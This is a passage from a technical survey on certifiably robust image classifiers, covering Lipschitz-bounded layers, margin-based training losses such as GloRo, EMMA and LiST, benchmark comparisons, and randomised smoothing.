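CPL was only slightly slower to train than an ordinary convolution, even though it performs two convolutions. The computation needed to build its weights grows with c² rather than c³, which helps most in large networks. LOT needs the most memory because it stores every Newton step for every frequency. With 64 channels, a 32 × 32 grid and ten iterations, a single LOT layer stores about 168 million numbers, compared with about 6 million for Cayley.

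The speed ranking changes once training is over. AOL and BCOP then run at the same speed as ordinary convolutions. Cayley takes about as long as CPL, and LOT takes about twice as long as Cayley because its code uses complex instead of real Fourier transforms. Cayley and LOT also need extra memory to store a matrix for each frequency. SOC has to repeat its convolutions for every image. Weighing time and memory against certified accuracy, Prach and colleagues recommend CPL for most purposes, SOC when computing time is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast.

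Later work has reduced several of these computational demands. BRO needs the same Fourier transforms as Cayley, but its weights take less computation to build because its V is low-rank. Lai and colleagues tried each type of layer in the same architecture, training on two 48 GB processors, and could fit twelve BRO layers, six Cayley layers or two LOT layers.

Some of the remaining overhead came from the software. Boissin and colleagues report that a network with AOC layers takes at most 1.13 times as long to train on ImageNet as one with ordinary convolutions, at 256 images per update. Their version of SOC computes the exponential once per update and stores it as a kernel, so the computation for this step no longer depends on the number of images. The stored kernel is larger, though, because four 3 × 3 convolutions in a row cover the same area as one 9 × 9 convolution. Boissin and colleagues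 suggest this version for small kernels and for convolutions that process each channel separately.

LipNeXt made much larger networks affordable. Hu and colleagues timed one pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors:

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet (built from BRO layers) | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
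| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

Part of this advantage comes from number formats. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format, so Hu and colleagues ran it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which take up even more memory.

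## Training for wide margins under a known bound

The layers of a 1-Lipschitz network limit how fast the scores can change, but the width of the margins depends on the training loss.

### Why plain cross-entropy can leave the radii near zero

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an image whose correct class leads by a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.01 at a margin of 4.6 (a probability of 99%). Widening the margin beyond 4.6 lowers the loss by at most another 0.01, so training does little to widen it further. At a margin of 4.6, the certified radius is 3.25 if the Lipschitz constant L is 1, but only 0.025 if L is 128.

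Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with L fixed at different values. The second and third columns below show the margin required for a radius of 36/255 and the probability that a two-class softmax assigns at that margin:

| L | Margin required | Probability | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 55% | 63.1% | 55.9% |
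| 4 | 0.80 | 69% | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 3.19 | 96% | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 6.39 | 99.8% | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 25.6 | almost 100% | 88.6% | 0.8% |

At L = 128, the loss is almost zero long before the margin reaches 25.6. Dividing this network's scores by 128 makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves its accuracy at 88.6%, but it still certifies almost nothing at 36/255. Brau and colleagues call such a network "certifiable but useless". Training a 1-Lipschitz network with a loss that multiplies its scores by 128 would lead to the same problem.

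Without any multiplication, by contrast, a 1-Lipschitz network's loss stays high even for easy images, so training widens their margins at the expense of hard ones. Only 63.1% of the network's predictions are correct, though most of those have a useful radius.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training puts a target radius c into the loss. An image of class y is certified at radius c if its score F_y exceeds every rival score F_j by more than √2·c·L. The method adds √2·c·L to every rival score and then computes the usual loss. After this shift, the correct class has the highest score only if the image is certified at c.

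In the earlier example, L = 2 and the scores are 4.0 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −1.0 for ship. With c = 0.3, the shift is 0.85, which raises the dog score to 3.45 and the ship score to −0.15. The probability of cat falls from 80% to 63%, and training continues to widen cat's lead.

The shift contains the product bound L, so gradient descent can also reduce the loss by lowering L. Estimating L by power iteration takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. The bound includes the batch normalisation layers, which can cancel the effect of a penalty on the weights alone. If c is too large, a constant function minimises the loss.

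On a small MNIST network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, an attack on the ordinary network found adversarial perturbations with a median length of 0.97. The product bound also tightened, from about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find in the ordinary network to 1.4 times after Lipschitz-margin training. So the product bound is loose in standard networks partly because of how people train them.

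The guarantees were weaker on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the median certified radius was just above 0.029. Changing how the network shrinks the image and training with c = 0.1 raised the radius above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%. The first network still resisted attack better than networks with norm penalties. Its accuracy under perturbations of length 0.5 was 55.1%, against 21.0% for weight decay, 20.4% for the spectral norm penalty and 17.9% for a Parseval network. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, about two percentage points lower than theirs.

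### Hinge loss, offset and temperature

The hinge loss states the same target more bluntly:

max(0, √2·L·ε − m).

It is zero once the image has a certified radius of ε, and below that it pushes equally hard on every image. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use cross-entropy with an offset ξ and a temperature t:

t · CE(softmax((F − ξ·e_y)/t), y),

where CE is the cross-entropy and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting ξ from the correct score affects the softmax in the same way as adding ξ to all the others. Setting t = 1 and ξ = √2·L·ε therefore gives Lipschitz-margin training.

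The temperature t determines how much images that have already passed the target still affect training. With two classes and ξ = √2·L·ε, the loss is t · ln(1 + e^((ξ − m)/t)), which approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. For an image whose margin m exceeds ξ by 0.5, the loss falls by 0.007 per unit of extra margin at t = 0.1, by 0.38 at t = 1 and by 0.48 at t = 5. A low temperature thus concentrates training on images near or below the target. According to Brau and colleagues, a high temperature improves CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

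Singla and colleagues (2022) rewarded wide margins more directly by subtracting γ · max(m, 0) from the cross-entropy, where m is the margin. Lai and colleagues criticise this term because its gradient jumps at m = 0 and can dominate the rest of the loss. The gradient with respect to m is zero for a misclassified image and has magnitude γ for a correctly classified one, however wide its margin already is. When the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, almost all of the remaining gradient comes from this term.

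### GloRo: abstaining as an extra class

GloRo, introduced by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turns certification into classification. It adds one more class, "abstain", with the score

F_abstain = max over j ≠ y of F_j + √2·L·ε,

where y is now the predicted class. This is the highest score that any rival could reach relative to y within a distance of ε. (The original formula has one Lipschitz constant per class, and adds those of y and j in place of √2·L.) The input counts as certified if the predicted class still beats "abstain".

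For cat 4.0, dog 2.6 and ship −1.0 with L = 2:

- At ε = 0.3, the abstain score is 2.6 + 0.85 = 3.45. Cat wins, so the input is certified at 0.3.
- At ε = 0.495, the abstain score is 4.0, and the two tie.
- At ε = 0.6, the abstain score is 2.6 + 1.70 = 4.30. The network abstains, although cat still beats dog and ship.

"Abstain" is never the correct label during training, so ordinary cross-entropy over all four scores penalises every image that isn't both correct and certified. At ε = 0.6, the softmax gives cat 38% and "abstain" 52%. Training can lower the abstain score by reducing either dog's score or L. If the class scores stayed the same, L would have to fall below 1.65 for the input to be certified.

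The network can also abstain when it is in use. Leino and colleagues prove that, with ε/2 in the formula, no two inputs within ε of each other can get different real classes. The network abstains in a strip between the classes, and training is meant to keep the images out of that strip.

#### Controlling the whole network through the loss

GloRo does not limit the norm of any individual layer. The bound L is the product of the layer norms, so lowering any one norm by 1% lowers L by 1%, and training can make the reduction wherever it does the least damage.

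Unlike a network with every layer's constant fixed at one, GloRo has no guaranteed bound before training. L has to be computed afterward by running power iteration until it converges, and a later section describes flaws in GloRo's code for this step. In exchange, training can adjust the overall scale of the scores as well as the distribution of the norms. On CIFAR-10 the product bound settled at 15.8, compared with more than ten million for a standard network. The steepest slope Leino and colleagues found was 11.0, so the bound was again fairly tight.

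They also tested a loss with separate terms for accuracy and robustness:

CE(F, y) + λ · KL(F with "abstain" ‖ F).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the class probabilities change when "abstain" is added. Training with this version certified more images than training with plain cross-entropy over the extended scores.

On CIFAR-10, GloRo reached a CRA of 58.4% at 36/255, compared with 51.3% for box constraint propagation (BCP), an earlier method that combines a global Lipschitz constant with a range of possible values for each unit. But GloRo used MinMax activations, while BCP used ReLU. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later reported that GloRo with ReLU reached only 49.3% on the same architecture, so MinMax seems to explain GloRo's whole advantage in accuracy. GloRo was still much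 faster per pass through the data, at 6.9 seconds compared with 47.5, although it needed four times as many passes.

### EMMA: a separate offset for each rival

GloRo's abstain score follows only the most threatening rival. On a dataset with a thousand classes, several rivals may be about equally close, and pushing one back can leave another in its place. EMMA, a loss from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), the paper that introduced LiResNet, raises every rival by its own offset:

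−ln( e^(F_y) / (e^(F_y) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(F_j + ε_j·K_j)) ).

K_j bounds the Lipschitz constant of the margin F_y − F_j, and ε_j is the radius that the loss requires against class j. The loss adjusts ε_j for each image during training.

Suppose K is 2.0 for dog and 2.83 for ship, and ε_j is 0.6 for both. The raised scores are then 3.8 and 0.7. Cat's score is higher than both, so the input is certified at radius 0.6. With the same constant of 2.83 for every rival, GloRo abstained at this radius.

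### Logit annealing: ignoring images that are already safe

Lai and colleagues observe that a Lipschitz network can't give every image a wide margin. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random labels of 1 and −1, and prove that the lower this complexity is, the higher the smallest margin loss the family can achieve. This is consistent with the earlier example of a 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels, because that network only had to get the labels right and its margins could be tiny.

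If total margin is limited, widening it for an easy image may take some away from a harder one. Their logit-annealing loss, which they use to train BRONet, therefore fades out as an image becomes safe:

−t · (1 − p)^β · ln p,

where p is the softmax probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature. With β = 0 this is the offset-and-temperature loss from before. With β = 2, an image at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one at p = 0.5 keeps 25%. The second image's loss is then about 165 times the first's, instead of 6.6 times, so training spends its effort on images that are still close to the target.

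### Training with local Lipschitz bounds

All the losses so far use a global Lipschitz constant, which bounds the slope even at inputs that look nothing like an image. In GloRo's CIFAR-10 network, the local slopes around test images averaged 3.7, about a quarter of the product bound. A local bound should therefore certify larger radii.

Leino and colleagues prove that a local bound has no advantage over a global one in principle. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, any two of those points with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. They divide the space into cells, each containing everything closest to one of the points, and define a new score as the signed distance to the nearest wall between cells with different predictions. Each point in the set is more than ε from such a wall, and the score has a global constant of 1, so the global constant certifies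 the same points. But training may not find this function, and the product bound on a network that computes it may be loose.

Huang and colleagues used local bounds in training. As in the local methods described earlier, for each image they find which ReLU units can't switch within distance ε. If a unit stays off, they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after it. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm. For example, if the two matrices are diag(3, 1) and diag(2, 1), the product bound is 6. At an image where the first hidden unit stays off, only the 1 in each matrix remains, so the local bound is 1.

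The method also caps each ReLU at a learned maximum θ, so that its output is constant for inputs above θ as well as below zero. An extra loss term pushes units toward these constant regions. The same approach works for MinMax with added upper and lower limits.

The method gave consistent but modest gains on CIFAR-10 at 36/255:

| Activation and loss | Clean accuracy, global bound | CRA, global bound | Clean accuracy, local bound | CRA, local bound |
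|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GloRo | 70.7% | 49.3% | 76.4% | 51.3% |
| ReLU, BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 70.7% | 54.3% |

With MinMax, their best network reached 60.7%, compared with 58.4% for GloRo. These gains depend on training with the local bound, since applying it to a finished BCP network raised CRA only from 51.3% to 51.8%.

The main drawback is computation, because every image needs its own spectral norms. In one layer, power iteration took 137 rounds on average to converge. Huang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by skipping images that the global bound already certifies and those that the network misclassifies, with or without an attack. For the network with a CRA of 54.3%, these groups make up 51.0% and 35.2% of the test images. The local bound certifies about a quarter of the remaining 13.8%.

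Training must also save the power-iteration vectors for every image and layer. With random starting vectors and two rounds per update, the final CRA was 0.5% instead of 54.3%. Poor norm estimates are the likely cause, since the loss can't limit a norm that the estimate misses.

### Maximising the certified radius directly

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, keep the global constant but reward the radius itself. Their loss is cross-entropy plus λ · g(R) for each correctly classified image, where g is a decreasing function and R is a smooth lower bound on the certified radius:

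R = −(1/t) · ln Σ_{j≠y} e^(−t·(F_y − F_j)/K_j).

K_j again bounds the Lipschitz constant of the lead over class j. In the example, K is 2.0 for dog and 2.83 for ship, which gives radii of 0.7 and 1.77. The certified radius is the smaller, 0.7. R is 0.40 at t = 1 and almost exactly 0.7 at t = 10. Unlike a plain minimum, R depends on every rival's radius, most strongly on the smallest.

They also developed a tighter bound, LipLT. It uses the fact that ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first part is linear, so one can multiply the surrounding matrices together before taking the norm. For two layers this gives

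L ≤ ½ · ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖,

which is never above the product bound. For the misaligned pair from earlier, it gives 2.5 instead of 4. A deeper network needs a number of norms that grows with the square of the depth, although a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel. On their MNIST network, √2 times the product bound was 2,760, while the LipLT bounds for individual pairs of classes averaged 64.

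The loss certified more images than its baselines on two of three datasets. On MNIST at radius 1.58, Fazlyab and colleagues reported a CRA of 63.4%, compared with 55.8% for Huang and colleagues. This was only 0.6 points above the best earlier result, the 62.8% that Leino and colleagues reported for GloRo with MinMax, but the gain is still notable because Fazlyab and colleagues used ReLU. On CIFAR-10, Fazlyab and colleagues reached 64.2%, compared with 60.7% for Huang and colleagues, with clean accuracy 2.6 points lower.

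On Tiny-ImageNet, Fazlyab and colleagues achieved 18.0% CRA and 24.0% clean accuracy, compared with 23.4% and 36.9% for Huang and colleagues. Fazlyab and colleagues describe their result as on par with the best methods, but their own figures don't support this. They acknowledge that computing a constant for each pair of classes becomes computationally demanding with many classes, and Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes form 19,900 pairs.

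### LiST: choosing the constant by calibration

LiST, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, adjusts L so that the network's probabilities are calibrated. When a calibrated classifier assigns a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Temperature scaling, the usual way to calibrate a finished network, divides its scores by a number T chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images. If T is above 1, the network was overconfident.

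LiST computes T after every pass through the training data and updates

L ← L/T.

LiST lowers the constant L when the network is overconfident and raises it when the network is underconfident, until T reaches 1. On CIFAR-10, L settled within 3% of about 34.7 from starting values between 0.01 and 10, after about 2,200 passes. LiST then fixes L and trains for another 100 passes with the held-out tenth of the training data added back. Chiron and colleagues prove that at least one L gives T = 1, assuming that the trained network changes continuously with L, but whether there is only one remains open.

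Without an offset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.8 percentage points for LiST and 1.6 for the best fixed constant, L = 32. The effect on robustness is less clear. In the main comparison, LiST has a CRA of 34.5%, against 30.8% for L = 32, but another table in the paper gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting.

With an offset of 3, LiST reached a CRA of 63.1% and a clean accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 62.1% and 78.2% for the network with L fixed at 4. LiST's probabilities were much better calibrated, with a calibration gap of 1.2 points instead of 13.5. Temperature scaling could also narrow the gap for the fixed network without changing its radii, but Chiron and colleagues compared all the methods without it.

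### Is a constant of one too rigid?

Chiron and colleagues argue that fixing L at 1 often limits what a network can express and prevents the wide margins that certification needs. Béthune and colleagues regard the value of L as only a choice of scale, because of the earlier rescaling argument.

The LiST experiments only appear to support the first view. Raising L from 1 to 4 improved clean accuracy by 15 points and CRA by 6, but a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve the same results, since dividing the scores of the L = 4 network by four leaves its accuracy and CRA exactly the same. Raising L changed the loss, because cross-entropy on a network with constant 4 is equivalent to cross-entropy at a temperature of ¼ on a 1-Lipschitz network. Chiron and colleagues state this equivalence and use it to remove the temperature from their loss. Their objection applies to a constant of one combined with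 a temperature of one.

The scale has to be right during training. Multiplying the scores of the finished L = 1 network by 1.85 calibrated it best, but left its accuracy at 63.1%. Among networks trained with different constants, the one with L = 32 was the best calibrated and was 86.7% accurate.

A larger constant may strengthen the branch of a residual block relative to the skip connection, which a temperature in the loss cannot do. LiST spreads L evenly over 18 layers, so each has a norm of about 1.22 when L is 34.7. This possible advantage remains untested because Chiron and colleagues didn't train a 1-Lipschitz version of the same network at several temperatures for comparison. Any gain in clean accuracy is probably small, since the 88.2% that Béthune and colleagues got from a small 1-Lipschitz network is close to the 88.6% at L = 128.

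## Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

The table below compares six kinds of network on four datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by CRA at radius 36/255, both in percent. The year is when each type of layer first appeared. "Generated images" are extra training images from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
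|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | no | 74.6 / 61.4 | 43.3 / 29.2 | – | – |
| SOC (2021) | 27 | no | 76.3 / 62.6 | 47.8 / 34.8 | – | – |
| SLL (2023) | 236 (Tiny-ImageNet: 1,100) | no | 73.3 / 64.8 | 47.8 / 36.7 | 32.1 / 23.2 | – |
| LiResNet (2023) | 83–98 | no | 81.0 / 69.8 | 53.0 / 40.2 | 40.9 / 26.2 | 47.3 / 35.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68–86 | no | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 49.3 / 37.6 |
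| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 (ImageNet: 2,000) | no | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68–86 | yes | 87.2 / 78.3 | 61.6 / 49.1 | – | 52.3 / 40.7 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 | yes | 92.7 / 81.7 | 63.6 / 55.2 | – | – |

The ImageNet column starts with LiResNet because, according to *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, no fast deterministic method had scaled to that dataset before. LipNeXt, from January 2026, still appears to hold the record among Lipschitz classifiers. The October 2026 survey by Brau and colleagues covers no newer classifier of this kind.

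At radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches a CRA of 22.4% with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for this result because they set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points. Their comparison at radius 1 includes only one earlier Lipschitz network, a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, which had a CRA of 14.2% and a clean accuracy of 18.8%.

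### Where the gains came from

On CIFAR-10, CRA for networks trained without generated images rose by almost 12 points from Cayley to LipNeXt. But the networks differ in size, architecture, loss and training time as well as in their layers. Prach and colleagues warn that larger models and longer training often improve results by themselves, which makes it hard to tell from published figures which method is best.

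Lai and colleagues ran a fairer test by changing only the type of convolution in a LiResNet trained with their logit-annealing loss and generated images. On CIFAR-10, the CRA at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% for LOT, with only two layers, to 78.3% for BRO. Cayley layers reached 77.7%, about 16 points more than the 2021 Cayley network, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from the architecture, the loss and the data. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is about 0.4 points, so the order of the best few layers could easily change in another test.

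The loss contributed 1.3 points of BRONet's 2.3-point gain over LiResNet on ImageNet. The BRO layers and changes to the architecture each contributed 0.5 points.

LipNeXt's gains come partly from its design and partly from its size. A version with 64 million parameters, slightly fewer than BRONet has, beats BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Quadrupling its parameters adds another 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Tiny-ImageNet.

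Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points in certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, but they exclude the BRONet trained with generated images, which is in their own table. LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of that network and has about 23 times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt used no generated images, and its clean accuracy is almost 5 points higher.

### Small and large radii

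The ranking on CIFAR-10 changes with the radius. These networks all trained without generated images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet, 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
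| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL classifies far fewer images correctly than the larger LipNeXt, but it certifies 68% of those at 108/255, compared with 51% for LipNeXt.

The most likely reason is the training loss, since a large offset or a high temperature favours large radii over clean accuracy. When Lai and colleagues tested every layer with the same loss, SLL no longer had an advantage at large radii or a clear disadvantage in clean accuracy. Its CRA at 108/255 was 53.3%, slightly below BRO's 54.5%, and its clean accuracy was 85.6%, close to BRO's 87.2%. The test didn't include AOL, so the explanation is less certain for AOL.

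Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed how much the loss alone can affect clean accuracy and CRA. They divided each image's scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t before computing a cross-entropy with an offset. At t = 0, multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the loss, so minimizing it doesn't require wide margins. At t = 0.1, tiny scores stay small after the division, so minimizing the loss requires larger scores, which a 1-Lipschitz network can produce only by using more of its allowed slope. The same architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% CRA at t = 0, and 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% CRA at t = 0.1. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

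### Depth and width at a fixed Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth, so it can be used to test how depth affects certified accuracy when the bound can't grow. Hu and colleagues trained versions of it on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured CRA at radius 1. In one experiment, they kept the width at 2,048 channels, so the number of parameters grew with depth. In another, they kept the total at about one billion parameters and made the deeper networks narrower.

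| Layers | Parameters at width 2,048 | Clean accuracy | CRA | Width at 1 billion parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

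At fixed width, certified robust accuracy (CRA) rises with depth up to 64 layers, then levels off. A deeper network can therefore keep its certified accuracy if its Lipschitz constant is fixed.

In the fixed-width experiment, each doubling of depth also doubles the number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that depth itself helps. Quadrupling the parameters of the 32-layer network by widening it from 2,048 to 4,096 channels raises CRA from 26.2% to 30.0%, while quadrupling them by deepening it to 128 layers raises CRA only to 26.8%.

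When every network has a billion parameters, the best depth is 32 layers, and the worst result is only 1.4 points lower. A sixteenfold change in depth therefore affects accuracy less than doubling the width does. In LipNeXt, information travels one pixel per layer, so some of the gain between 8 and 32 layers may come from relating more distant parts of the image. An ordinary convolutional network could do this with larger kernels.

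Two of the figures need caution. The network with 128 layers and 2,048 channels has a CRA of 26.8% in one experiment and 28.9% in the other. This difference of 2.1 points is larger than the whole range of results at a billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues don't explain it. If 28.9% is right, CRA at fixed width was still rising at 128 layers. The clean accuracy of 30.7% at 8 layers also looks low, since a 32-layer network of width 1,024 has almost the same CRA (22.9%) but a clean accuracy of 40.5%.

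### Generated images

Without extra data, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters on the small datasets raised clean accuracy but lowered CRA. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which margins on the training images keep growing while robustness on new images falls. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images to the training data raised the CRA of the 256-million-parameter network from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the parameters then raised it to 81.7%.

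Adding generated images to the training data raised BRONet's CRA by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 (four million images), 8.9 on CIFAR-100 (one million) and 3.1 on ImageNet (two million). The smaller gain on ImageNet is unsurprising, because it already has far more training images than either CIFAR dataset. The gain on CIFAR-10 grew with the radius, reaching 12 points at 108/255.

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), Hu, Leino and colleagues combined generated images with large orthogonal dense layers at the end of a LiResNet, improving on earlier deterministic results by up to 8.5 points. They filtered the images with a model that, according to Prach and Lampert, had itself been trained on 940 million images. A network trained this way therefore benefits indirectly from far more data than its own training set contains, so comparing it with one trained only on CIFAR-10 reflects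 differences in data as well as method.

### How certified accuracy grows with the training set

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of CRA at 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less.

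The 5-point rule can only hold over a limited range. CRA can't fall below chance or rise above 100%, so the full curve is S-shaped. The curve starts almost flat on CIFAR-100, where the networks perform worst, and flattens near the top on MNIST. BRONet's four million generated images amount to 6.3 doublings of the CIFAR-10 training set. At 5 points per doubling, they would have added 32 points to a CRA of 70.6%, taking it past 100%. The actual gain was 7.7 points. Prach and Lampert also saw the improvement fade when they added generated images without enlarging the model. They suggest that the lower quality of these images may be partly responsible.

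The low test results reflect poor generalisation rather than too little capacity. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network of dense layers for 3,000 passes without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), using an offset of √2, which corresponds to a target radius of 1. The network reached almost perfect CRA on the CIFAR-10 training images even at radius 1, but did far worse on the test images.

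#### Why robustness may need more data than accuracy

This gap between accuracy and robustness can provably be extreme. Suppose each input has d − 1 coordinates that are 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of 1 or −1 to each combination. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny positive number δ. Its sign is enough to classify every input correctly, but a perturbation of size δ can set it to zero, so a robust classifier can't use it. A robust classifier has to learn the rule from the other coordinates, and it has only a 50% chance of guessing the label of a combination that is missing from the training data.

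For n training examples, d is chosen so that there are at least 64n combinations. The training data then covers at most one in 64 of them, and any learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, because small perturbations of the large coordinates can't change the rule's output.

Real images don't follow an arbitrary rule, but CIFAR-10 has something in common with this example. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on images containing only some of the components:

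| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy of a standard network | CRA of a 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and last 2,560 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

A standard network can correctly classify 85% of the images from the components after the first 512, even though these hold only 2% of the variance. A 1-Lipschitz network can't use this information because the differences are too small to give useful margins, and its CRA of 9% is about what guessing would give.

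This doesn't prove that lack of data is the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. The first 512 components alone support a CRA of 61%, and nobody knows how much additional robust information they contain. But simply collecting more images would help little. Prach and Lampert roughly estimate that the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical test image to have a training image within a distance of about 1.

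### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without restricting its layers. It starts from any base classifier f and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that f chooses most often over all possible noise. If p is the probability of that class, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

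where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

#### Smoothing imposes a Lipschitz bound

This radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in x for any base classifier.

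To see why, move x in some direction u of length 1. The probability p then changes at the rate

E[ 1(f(x + δ) = y) · (δ·u) ] / σ²,

where δ is the noise, y is the class and 1(…) equals 1 when f chooses y and 0 otherwise. For a given p, this rate is largest if f chooses y exactly for the noise vectors that point furthest along u. Its value is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two cancels φ and leaves 1/σ. Since the same limit holds in every direction, 1/σ bounds the slope everywhere.

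The prediction is safe while p stays above one half, or equivalently while Φ⁻¹(p) is positive. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by its Lipschitz constant, 1/σ, gives the certified radius. If one also tracks the runner-up's probability p₂, both scores have constant 1/σ, and the radius becomes σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The same divisor of 2 applies to separate 1-Lipschitz networks.

Randomized smoothing averages a base classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the image. The noise level sets a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the averaged classifier, however steep or deep the base classifier is. More noise lowers this bound but makes the images harder to recognise, so many recent systems remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image.

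#### The number of noisy copies

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from N noisy copies of the image. It then uses a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. Even if all N copies get the same class, that bound is only α^(1/N). With α = 0.001, the largest radius the method can certify is:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
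|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

With σ = 0.25, randomized smoothing cannot certify a radius of 1 even with 100,000 noisy copies of an image. Hu and colleagues write that it usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, and that most studies therefore test on at most 1,000 images. A Lipschitz network needs one pass per image. Processing many noisy copies at once also multiplies the memory needed, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*.

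The certificate can also be wrong. According to Hu and colleagues, the error rate is usually below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. A lower rate takes more copies. When the vote is unanimous, N only has to grow with the logarithm of 1/α, so going from one error in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many copies. Computing time is a stronger objection. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to reduce it, and includes CIFAR-10 tests with 10,000 samples on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer.

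#### Choosing the noise for each image

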